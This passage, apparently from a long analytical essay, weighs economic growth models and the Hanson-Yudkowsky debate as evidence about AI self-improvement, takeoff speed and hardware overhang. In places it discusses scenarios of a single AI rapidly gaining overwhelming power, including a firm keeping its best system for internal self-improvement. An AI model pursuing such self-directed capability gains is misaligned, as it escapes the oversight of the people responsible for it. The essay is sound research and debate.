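Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Random errors in the population figures should have made the pattern harder to find, because undercounting people at one date makes the growth that follows look faster than it was. The result is less secure when Kremer uses only 11 evenly spaced dates, because the slope doubles and the line clearly misses zero.

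The idea that more people produce more ideas can also be tested without estimates of ancient populations. The end of the last ice age, around 12,000 years ago, cut several parts of the world off from one another. If the idea is right, the largest regions should have ended up with the best technology. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer as saying that by 1500 the Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, fire-making and bone needles. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* recounts how the isolated society on Flinders Island, the smallest region, eventually died out. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, notes that population density also rises with land area across all five regions.

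Kremer's theory predicts this order, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The comparison supports the first step of the loop, but it can't show whether technology in any region improved smoothly or in jumps, because it includes only where each region ended up.

On Kremer's fitted line, the 2019 population of 7.6 billion should have been growing by about 4 per cent a year, but it was growing by about 1.1 per cent. Kremer had already explained why the loop would break at its third step. A population can only grow so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, extra people no longer use up all the gains, so income per person rises. In poor societies, higher incomes had meant faster population growth. At high incomes, people have fewer children, partly because time spent raising them costs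 more in lost wages and partly because education increases, so new ideas mostly raise incomes instead of population.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this change in fertility, combined with growth theory, explains both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150. On this view, the failure of the 1960 forecast is consistent with more inventors producing faster progress, but it shows that the acceleration depends on extra output leading to extra inventors. AI workers might restore that link.

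### Putting chance into the curve

Roodman applied the idea to world product instead of population, in a paper finished in June 2020 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world product, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and δ covers steady losses such as wear and forgotten skills. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and corresponds to p − 1 in the earlier growth equation. Growth is therefore singular whenever B is above zero, unless losses or bad luck are large enough to prevent it.

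The Coefficient Giving article, which Roodman wrote for general readers, shows where the acceleration comes from. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each of the four inputs grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

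Roodman added randomness to his growth model because a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. Ordinary curve-fitting treats such an event as an error at one date and ignores its later effects. A random model also handles data points better when they are sometimes 5,000 years apart and sometimes ten. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make growth to infinity possible rather than inevitable.

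In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, one history took off by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. The median explosion date was AD 1527. Actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a close fit. The best estimate of B was 0.55. Even with randomness included, world product in the model almost always reaches infinity. Starting from world product in 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever comes.

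The narrow range understates the uncertainty because it holds only if the model is right. Using annual data after 1950, or starting the series a million years ago, gives median dates between 2041 and 2073. Fitting the model to population alone gives 2175. The predicted date also gets later as new data are added. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years.

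Without its random shocks, the fitted equation predicts a growth rate for each past value of world product. With B at 0.55, the predicted rate doubles whenever the economy becomes about 3.5 times larger.

| Year | World product (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate in the equation | Actual yearly growth to the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8.4 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970 | 13.8 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
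| 1980 | 20.0 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 27.1 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 36.8 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 53.7 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 2019 | 73.6 | 7.1% | – |

The equation predicts that growth would more than triple over this period, but actual growth fell by more than a quarter. By 2019 the model's forecast started from a growth rate about twice the real one, so it predicts the explosion much too early.

Roodman ran a stricter check, fitting the model only to earlier data each time and measuring how unusual the next observation was. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is a substantial concession to Hanson's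 side. The errors in Roodman's preferred fit also fail a test of independence, which Roodman had found missing from Hanson's paper. If the errors were independent, correlation this strong would arise less than 1 per cent of the time.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and natural resources can run down. In one simulation that includes depletion, the explosion turns into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate or crash. Standard theory is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because its models usually produce steady growth only by assuming that some input, such as technology, grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

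Roodman thinks the slowdown could be permanent or last a century or so, and notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. A comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* gives a reason to take the current one more seriously. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, yet it now grows at little more than half the rate it did then. Kremer's population series contains a longer slow spell, from 200 BC to AD 1000, but the population less than doubled during it. If size determines growth, growth should speed up more over three doublings than over less than one, so the recent slowdown is stronger evidence against such a model.

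### How good are the ancient numbers?

Recent growth is well measured, but the case for continuous acceleration before the industrial revolution depends on much weaker figures. Garfinkel's 2020 critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concentrates on those figures. Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found "very little empirical support" for it. He examined the single speculative paragraph behind Kremer's early figures, along with several archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not used before. The best-grounded of those datasets were weakly in tension with steady acceleration. A one-off transition around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

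Garfinkel also questions Kremer's mechanism. Kremer's model may not produce runaway growth at all if one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data, and histories of agriculture suggest that innovation drove less of premodern growth than it does in the model.

Christiano, replying on the same page, accepts much of the complaint about data. In the standard series, population grows faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the previous 10,000 years, but Christiano notes that this would not hold if the AD 1 population were off by a factor of 1.5. Kremer's figures put that population at 170 million, which gives an average doubling time of about 1,850 years before AD 1 and about 1,130 years after it. If the population were 255 million, 1.5 times as many, growth would slow instead, with the doubling time rising from about 1,670 years to about 2,030.

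Christiano still favours continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, the period with the best data, and he thinks a series of three exponentials fits that period badly. He also distrusts population estimates from radiocarbon-dated remains, because a change in how people live may change how much they leave behind. He grants that his case would be weaker if there had been no growth at all before farming. *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

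Christiano's point about the period after 1500 is weaker than it looks, because growth also speeds up during a gradual change from one growth mode to another, as in Hanson's account of the shift to industry. The two accounts differ on whether growth was already speeding up during the farming era, and the figures for that era are too poor to settle the question. Garfinkel's conclusion of "significant ignorance" seems right. That ignorance is a reason not to use ancient history to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, but it doesn't show that growth came in jumps.

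### Growth by equal steps

Data for the past century are much better, and they point to a third pattern. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount, not by the constant percentage that economists usually assume. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. (Jones here is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones whose research model appears above.)

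American productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5 per cent of its 1947 level. The growth rate was therefore 2.5 per cent at first, but it falls as productivity rises. After 40 years productivity had doubled and the rate was 1.25 per cent. Doubling again from there takes 80 years, and by year 60 the rate was down to 1 per cent. This additive growth is the case p = 0 in the growth equation. Under additive growth, the productivity slowdown of recent decades, which has puzzled economists, is to be expected.

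Jones and colleagues fitted the exponential and additive models to American data from 1947 to 1983 and projected both forward to 2019. The exponential forecast was far too high, while the additive one stayed close to the actual path. They then used data from 1890 to 2022 to make forecasts ten years ahead, and compared how much probability each model had given to what happened. The data did not distinguish between the models before about 1960. By 2022 the additive model's probability was close to 1, even for someone who strongly believed in exponential growth at the start. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

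These results cover productivity in particular countries, and world product can grow faster because workers and capital also multiply. Jones and colleagues claim only that equal steps are a useful approximation, and say they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. They infer that past progress does little to enlarge the next step, which corresponds to a β of about 1 in Charles Jones's research model if research effort stays fixed. But American research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s. If that effort produced the steps, equal steps have required more and more researchers, and ideas have been getting harder to find even faster than a β of 1 implies.

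The steps have also varied in size. In the longer American series, they rose between the 1930s and 1950 from about 2 per cent of the 1890 level of productivity each year to about 7 per cent. Neither model could have predicted this change from earlier data.

### What each pattern would mean for the next few decades

| Pattern | World in 2047 if the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| Continuous acceleration (Roodman's fit) | An even chance that world product has already become infinite |
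| Growth modes (Hanson) | Growth at roughly the industrial rate, unless a jump has cut the doubling time to weeks |
| Equal steps (Jones and colleagues) | American productivity growing by about 0.7 per cent a year, down from about 0.8 per cent in 2026 |

The forecasts differ this much because the rest of history has a different weight in each of the three patterns, although all three include the same post-war decades. Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations, most of them from before 1900. Jones and colleagues use no data from before 1890. An accelerating curve can fit twelve thousand years of data well and still fit the last sixty years poorly, and those sixty years matter most for forecasting the next twenty.

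Continuous acceleration is the boldest of the three forecasts, because it needs no new event to cause the explosion, and it has the worst recent record. The 1960 population curve has failed outright, and world product has been moving away from Roodman's curve for decades. I would not use either curve to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen.

Equal steps and growth modes are easier to reconcile, because a long run of equal steps could be what growth looks like between jumps. The change of the 1930s is a small example of such a jump. The additive trend is good evidence about growth under present conditions but poor evidence against a future break. Kremer's loop suggests it would matter whether the number of inventors again rises with output. A forecaster who thinks it will has reason to expect acceleration, but can't take its speed from the old curves. Those come from a world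 in which every new inventor had to be born and raised, so the forecaster has to estimate the speed from how the new inventors work.

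## Can economic doubling times tell us anything about AI that improves itself?

People with much the same brains produced all the economic growth in history. Yudkowsky thinks this makes past growth curves useless as a guide to AI that can redesign itself. Hanson thinks past accelerations are still the best guide, and trusts them more than a new, untested theory. They argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains both exchanges. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

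Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both considered long-run trends suggestive but weak evidence. They differed most over the chance that a single AI would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

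### Would one project run ahead?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. The team had a head start of many years but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

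According to Hanson, a leader's advantage is larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices or if winning one round helps with the next, and smaller if competitors can see one another's work, share standards or need one another's products. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more widely. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. If information keeps leaking, improvements in AI will spread through copying and trade, and the whole economy will speed up.

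Yudkowsky answers by comparing economic growth with evolution. In the early 2010s China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of the ancestors of chimpanzees because no genes passed between them. Whether one AI project could pull ahead of the others therefore depends on whether its improvements spread to them.

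Improvements would stay within one project if AI designs were so different that an improvement to one was useless to another, or if projects kept their methods secret. Even a one-week lead might then be decisive, if the leader's abilities rose sharply in that time. If designs were similar, a project could earn more by selling an improvement to many others than by using it alone. Yudkowsky expected a single winner, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh everything else. But he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code, and said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

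Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the same issue in the Jane Street debate. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson opposed it. Hanson later wrote that the answer depends on the size of the undiscovered insights into how to design minds. A few big insights would favour a single winner, while many small ones would leak to competitors.

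Events since then fit Hanson's view better on this point, since several companies now build leading AI models with broadly similar designs. Both men also made poor guesses. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive before AI designed directly by people. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI predicts the structure of proteins only after a long run of self-improvement, but DeepMind largely solved that problem in 2020 with AlphaFold, a specialised program that did not improve itself. None of this shows how well improvements will spread once AI does most of the research, because a company could then stop selling its best system and use it only to build the next one.

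### Unchanged brains

Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended Moore's law at the same steady rate past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this has cause and effect the wrong way round. Moore's law is a result of engineers thinking, so its pace depends on how fast they think. He estimates that physics allows thought about a million times faster than ours, so that a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. It would be very odd if engineers thinking at that speed still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

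Economists know a similar argument as the Lucas critique. For years, while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. When the bank began to accept more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern broke down. In 1976 Robert Lucas concluded that economists should model the behaviour that produces such a pattern, because the pattern may change when policy does. Yudkowsky treats an economic doubling time as a pattern of this kind. It describes what human researchers have achieved, and he sees no reason for it to stay the same when the researchers change.

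Yudkowsky still accepts the outside view for some forecasts. He thinks people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by remembering when they finished last year than by planning the trip in detail. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended Moore's law to 2015. But when the causes change, he recommends the "weak inside view", his term for reasoning about the new causes and accepting only loose conclusions. He was willing to say that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster, but not that any particular doubling time would halve.

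Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned that errors build up quickly when people reason about details, and that people can always find a reason why their own case is an exception. He argued that new concepts are easy to invent, so they should first prove useful on subjects with plenty of data. Hanson was not certain of his own method either. When Yudkowsky asked, he put the chance that the series of growth modes would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

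They also disagreed about what would make an AI economy grow. In Hanson's model of software copies of human brains, the extra growth comes from making more copies. Yudkowsky thinks extra workers are the least valuable thing to buy with computing power. He argues that a hundred people usually can't do in one year what ten people do in ten, and that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Faster, larger or better-designed minds should bring higher returns, so he expects Hanson's growth estimates to be too low. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that omitting them does not mean treating them as negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but said the factors missing here would all make growth faster.

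That is true of the factors he lists. Others push the opposite way, including the time it takes to run experiments and build chip factories, which would not shrink just because the engineers were thinking faster. The Lucas critique shows that the old doubling time need not hold, but it can't show whether the new one will be shorter, or by how much.

### Which past cases count?

A forecaster who takes the outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. People have proposed very different reference classes for an intelligence explosion.

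| Past cases | Proposed by | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | Hanson | The whole economy moves to a much shorter doubling time |
| Moore's law | Kurzweil | Computing power keeps doubling at its usual pace |
| The first self-copying molecules, and human brains | Yudkowsky | A new kind of process quickly leaves the old ones behind |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A commenter in an online discussion | Nothing happens, as in every earlier case |

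Yudkowsky argues that if everyone sees a different reference class as the obvious one, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for the outside view to work. It works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is very much like last year's. He also knows no way to settle a dispute over reference classes, whereas people with rival theories about causes can at least look for evidence that favors one theory over another.

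But reasoning from causes has no track record here either. Yudkowsky tried to think of a past case in which such reasoning had conflicted with a simple trend after a change this deep, but could not find one.

I would choose cases that share the relevant cause, a change in the minds that do the inventing. Farming and industry don't qualify, because the inventors' minds stayed the same. The evolution of human brains does qualify, but it is a single case and took millions of years. The most relevant reference class is therefore too small to give a doubling time.

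### Brains, chess programs and chips

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tries to avoid such analogies by looking for evidence on the returns to "cognitive reinvestment", an AI's use of its own improvements to improve itself further. The main sceptical position he wants to test is that each further gain takes exponentially more effort. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effort as the last, an AI that reinvests its gains will soon get almost nothing back.

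**Human evolution.** About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. The later improvement took less time than the earlier one, whereas it might have taken ten times as long if each step were much harder than the last. Brain size is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better "algorithms" in the brain had made extra thinking less worthwhile, natural selection could have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Instead, the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

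He admits that this is weak evidence about the size of the returns. Evolution may have favoured intelligence more and more strongly over time, in which case the pace could have stayed steady even as returns fell. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate, and a species can only gain language once. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already had all such one-off gains, since people still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. Even on his reading, brain size grew only fourfold, which is two doublings. That growth is good evidence against the claim that intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't show what would happen over a thousandfold improvement.

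Chess programs have gained much more from better software than from a doubling of computing power. Each doubling adds a roughly constant number of points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which seems to support the sceptics. But by Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of that computing power. A player with a 500-point Elo lead should win about 95 per cent of the available game points. Human programmers made these improvements, so chess shows that software can improve quickly but not that it can improve itself.

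Computing power has grown faster than the research effort behind it. Yudkowsky argues that if the researchers themselves ran on computer chips, almost any reasonable model that fits this history would predict faster progress.

The estimates of Bloom, Jones and colleagues support him for chips but not for technology in general. If research effort in Jones's equation rises in proportion to the technology, A, and λ is 1, then the exponent p is 2 − β. For Moore's law, β is 0.2, so p is 1.8 and growth accelerates. The American economy has a β of 3, which makes p −1, so growth slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

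How quickly an AI can reinvest matters as much as the size of the return. In Fermi's reactor, 1,000 neutrons led to about 1,000.6 in the next generation, and the total doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same return and no late neutrons, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI could likewise reinvest quickly by rewriting its code, or slowly by waiting years for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky points out that a return of 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than a hundredfold return once a year. Reinvested every hour, the smaller return multiplies the original amount about 6,300 times in a year. Economic history contains no measure of how quickly an AI could reinvest.

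### What Yudkowsky wanted to see formalised

Most of Yudkowsky's argument is informal, and he describes three steps for turning it into a proper model:

1. Write down each position as a set of curves relating investment to results, exactly enough that anyone can calculate what follows. State which curves the historical evidence rules out.
2. Put the rival positions into one common model, to find the assumptions on which they differ.
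3. Give each remaining curve a probability, adjust the probabilities to fit the evidence, and work out what they imply for AI.

Cunningham and colleagues' growth models are close to the first step. Yudkowsky thought the third step would be easy to get wrong. He expected it to give, at best, crude answers to a few questions, such as how capable an AI must be to sustain its own improvement, how fast it would improve around the human level, and whether one project or the whole economy would take off.

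Yudkowsky did not expect this approach to give a date for advanced AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, several years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman had median estimates for the arrival of advanced AI that were 45 years apart, and neither claimed to know the right decade. This caution is sensible, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own conclusion, because he assigned a high probability to a very fast takeoff before anyone had completed the first step.

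### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The "singularity hypothesis", as Thorstad uses the term, is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the philosophers who defend it have not supported its assumptions about growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but asks why accelerating growth should then continue for so long.

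Chalmers's argument goes from AI at the human level, to AI more intelligent than any human, to superintelligence. The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence about later stages. Thorstad also argues that intelligence and design ability are not the same thing, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

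Both objections succeed against the example. Chalmers has a good reply to the second. He says the argument doesn't need intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that improves itself and brings other important abilities along with it. The first objection is harder to answer. If superintelligence means a hundredfold improvement and each generation gains 10 per cent, the thesis has to hold for 49 generations, and one example from the 1940s can't establish that. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

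Bostrom's argument uses an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort each additional unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. For this to happen, recalcitrance must be inversely proportional to intelligence, I. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power rises in proportion to I, so the rate of improvement is proportional to I². This is the case p = 2, in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

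Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. He concludes that the historical record suggests rising recalcitrance and would not support even exponential growth in intelligence.

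The point about effort weakens Bostrom's model much less than the point about transistors does. By the end, each doubling took about 18 times as much research as an early one, but it also added millions of times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor, which is what recalcitrance would measure here, still fell enormously. Correcting Bostrom's model for the extra research lowers p from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still singular. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on how intelligence is related to computing power.

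On that question he cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, at least, this depends on the choice of scale. Every 400-point lead on the Elo scale multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. We therefore can't tell from a straight line on an Elo chart whether intelligence has grown exponentially. A more useful measure for this purpose would be how much AI research a system can do.

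Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. He adds that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits on energy, materials or money. Both points suggest that an explosion would end, but neither shows whether it would end after one doubling or twenty.

Thorstad's general principle is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky would answer that the alternative also needs an explanation, because there is no known reason for improving AI to become sharply harder just as it reaches the human level. This is a fair answer to someone who expects progress to stop there, but Thorstad only expects it to slow at some point. He has shown that Chalmers and Bostrom did not justify confidence in growth over many orders of magnitude. He goes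 further when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which does not follow from a lack of support for it.

### Economic doublings as a yardstick

In *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 blog post, Christiano used economic doubling times to define a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than today. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely, because before anyone builds AI that can double the economy in a year, somebody will probably build slightly weaker AI that already speeds up growth a great deal.

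Some explosions easily meet this definition of a slow takeoff. When p is 2, for example, successive doublings might take eight, four, two and one years. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the model reaches infinity soon after the one-year doubling.

Hanson's forecast, by contrast, describes a takeoff about as fast as Christiano's definition of a slow one allows, or slightly faster. In the year-by-year example from his 2004 essay, 2045 is the first year in which the economy more than doubles. If growth in 2041 is 7 per cent, the economy grows only 1.98-fold over the four years before 2045, so the forecast narrowly fails to meet the definition. Hanson still expects the gains to be widely shared. How fast growth accelerates and how widely the gains spread are separate matters, although participants in the 2008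 debate often treated them together.

The definition sorts possible futures by the shape of their growth but doesn't predict which one will happen. A four-year doubling would meet it whether it began in 2030 or 2130. The definition is also based only on output. If a company used its best AI entirely for its own research, capability could rise very quickly while world product hardly changed, and the explosion would meet the definition late or not at all.

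### What carries over from economic history

The most secure lesson of the growth record is that growth rates can change by a large factor. Yudkowsky's objection strengthens this lesson, since a change in who does the inventing is the kind of change that might produce a new rate. The record also supports Hanson's view on sharing, but only when rivals can see and copy an improvement. Its benefits then spread widely, as they did in industry. We can't infer from past growth rates whether AI companies will let their rivals see enough for this to happen.

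The jumps to farming and industry can't be used to predict the size of the next one, because their size depended on what human inventors could do and how quickly people could adopt the results. If AI replaces those inventors, there is no longer that reason to expect a jump of similar size. The doubling time could fall below two weeks if returns to self-improvement are high, or there could be no jump at all if they are low.

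Another reason not to rely on the predicted date is that the start of an AI-driven acceleration depends on when AI can do AI research, even if earlier growth modes began when the economy reached a certain size. The size of the world economy affects that timing only indirectly, through the money available for computers and staff.

Neither man has changed his basic position much. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still thought that a sudden takeover by one self-improving system would require several unlikely things to happen together. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, and they consider that outcome much easier to predict than when such AI will arrive.

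As Yudkowsky argues, doubling times from an economy where humans do the inventing can't be used to forecast growth once AIs do it. But Hanson is right to distrust an alternative forecast without numbers. It would need estimates of the returns to AI research and of how long each round of improvement takes. The outcome also depends on how much computing power is available at the start, because that limits how many artificial researchers can begin work at once.

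## Would a later breakthrough make for a faster explosion?

The longer people take to work out how to program a human-level AI, the more computing power will be available when somebody succeeds. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used this to forecast the speed of an explosion rather than its date. They argued that an early explosion should begin gradually and a late one should be sudden. Sandberg (2010) summarised the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, the day after they presented it at a conference in Munich.

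### Predicting AI from the price of computers

They started from what they called the "hardware argument", which several well-known writers on AI had made in one form or another:

1. Computers will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap within several decades.
2. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
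3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The blog version allows 30 years for the second step and ends with an intelligence explosion by 2070.

The argument needs a figure for the brain's processing power. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimates this from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec expected computers of that power to be cheap in the 2020s, and this part of his forecast held up well. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performs about 100 trillion operations a second and rents for a dollar an hour.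 But Moravec kept changing his date for AI itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists a 1988 prediction that it would arrive in 2010 and a 1999 prediction that it would arrive in 2040.

Two of the writers associated with the hardware argument doubted that software would keep pace with hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that brain-scale hardware cost $10 million and that the price would halve every four years, which brings it to about $300,000 after twenty years. But he thought the "most critical bottleneck" was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anything from one year to fifty. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied largely on the hardware trend to forecast superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but thought that writing the software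 would involve many false starts. If so, superhuman intelligence would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, and might surprise even the researchers responsible.

### Why better computers were not enough

Critics usually attack that step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it think. Sandberg writes that much of the talk dealt with how far hardware had improved AI. It had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision. It had also let researchers use larger data sets, and the growth of the industry had drawn more clever people into computer science. But better software often brought larger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had risen a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

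In chess, software lagged behind hardware. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer, but *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 1994 desktop processor. Ordinary office computers could therefore have played champion-level chess before Deep Blue did, if anyone had had the program.

The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because for much of the period AI researchers used very little of that growth. According to Moravec, general computer power rose 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while typical AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. Funding had shrunk, more groups shared it, and some researchers believed the early machines should have been powerful enough. In a comment published with the essay, Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of progress following hardware came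 from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. In the fields those researchers preferred, they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both knowledge and computing power. Recent large neural networks favour Moravec's side, since they acquire their knowledge by using computing power to process data.

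Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI progress was held up by steps that have to happen one after another. Important new algorithms are rare. An experiment takes time to design and run, and researchers can't plan the next one until they have the result. Like Yudkowsky, Sandberg doubts that ten times as many people could do ten years' research in one. If he is right, λ in Jones's equation is below 1. Progress on software would then be slow and irregular, while hardware kept improving.

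### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Suppose hardware is the limit, and researchers know roughly what to build but are waiting for a machine big enough to run it. The first human-level AI will then appear as soon as the richest project can afford the hardware, and it will use nearly all of that hardware, leaving little room for a second copy. More AI labour has to wait for more hardware, so the explosion starts at about the pace of Moore's law.

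If software is the limit, computers pass the brain's processing power and keep improving for years with no human-level AI to run on them. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang. When somebody finds the missing idea, they can run many copies of the AI, or a smaller number of faster or larger ones. The breakthrough may follow years of disappointing results, so there might be little warning.

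If computing power doubles every two years, a 20-year delay allows ten doublings. A project that could have run one human-level AI at the start of the delay can run about 1,000 when the software works.

| Delay between sufficient hardware and working software | Copies on the first day |
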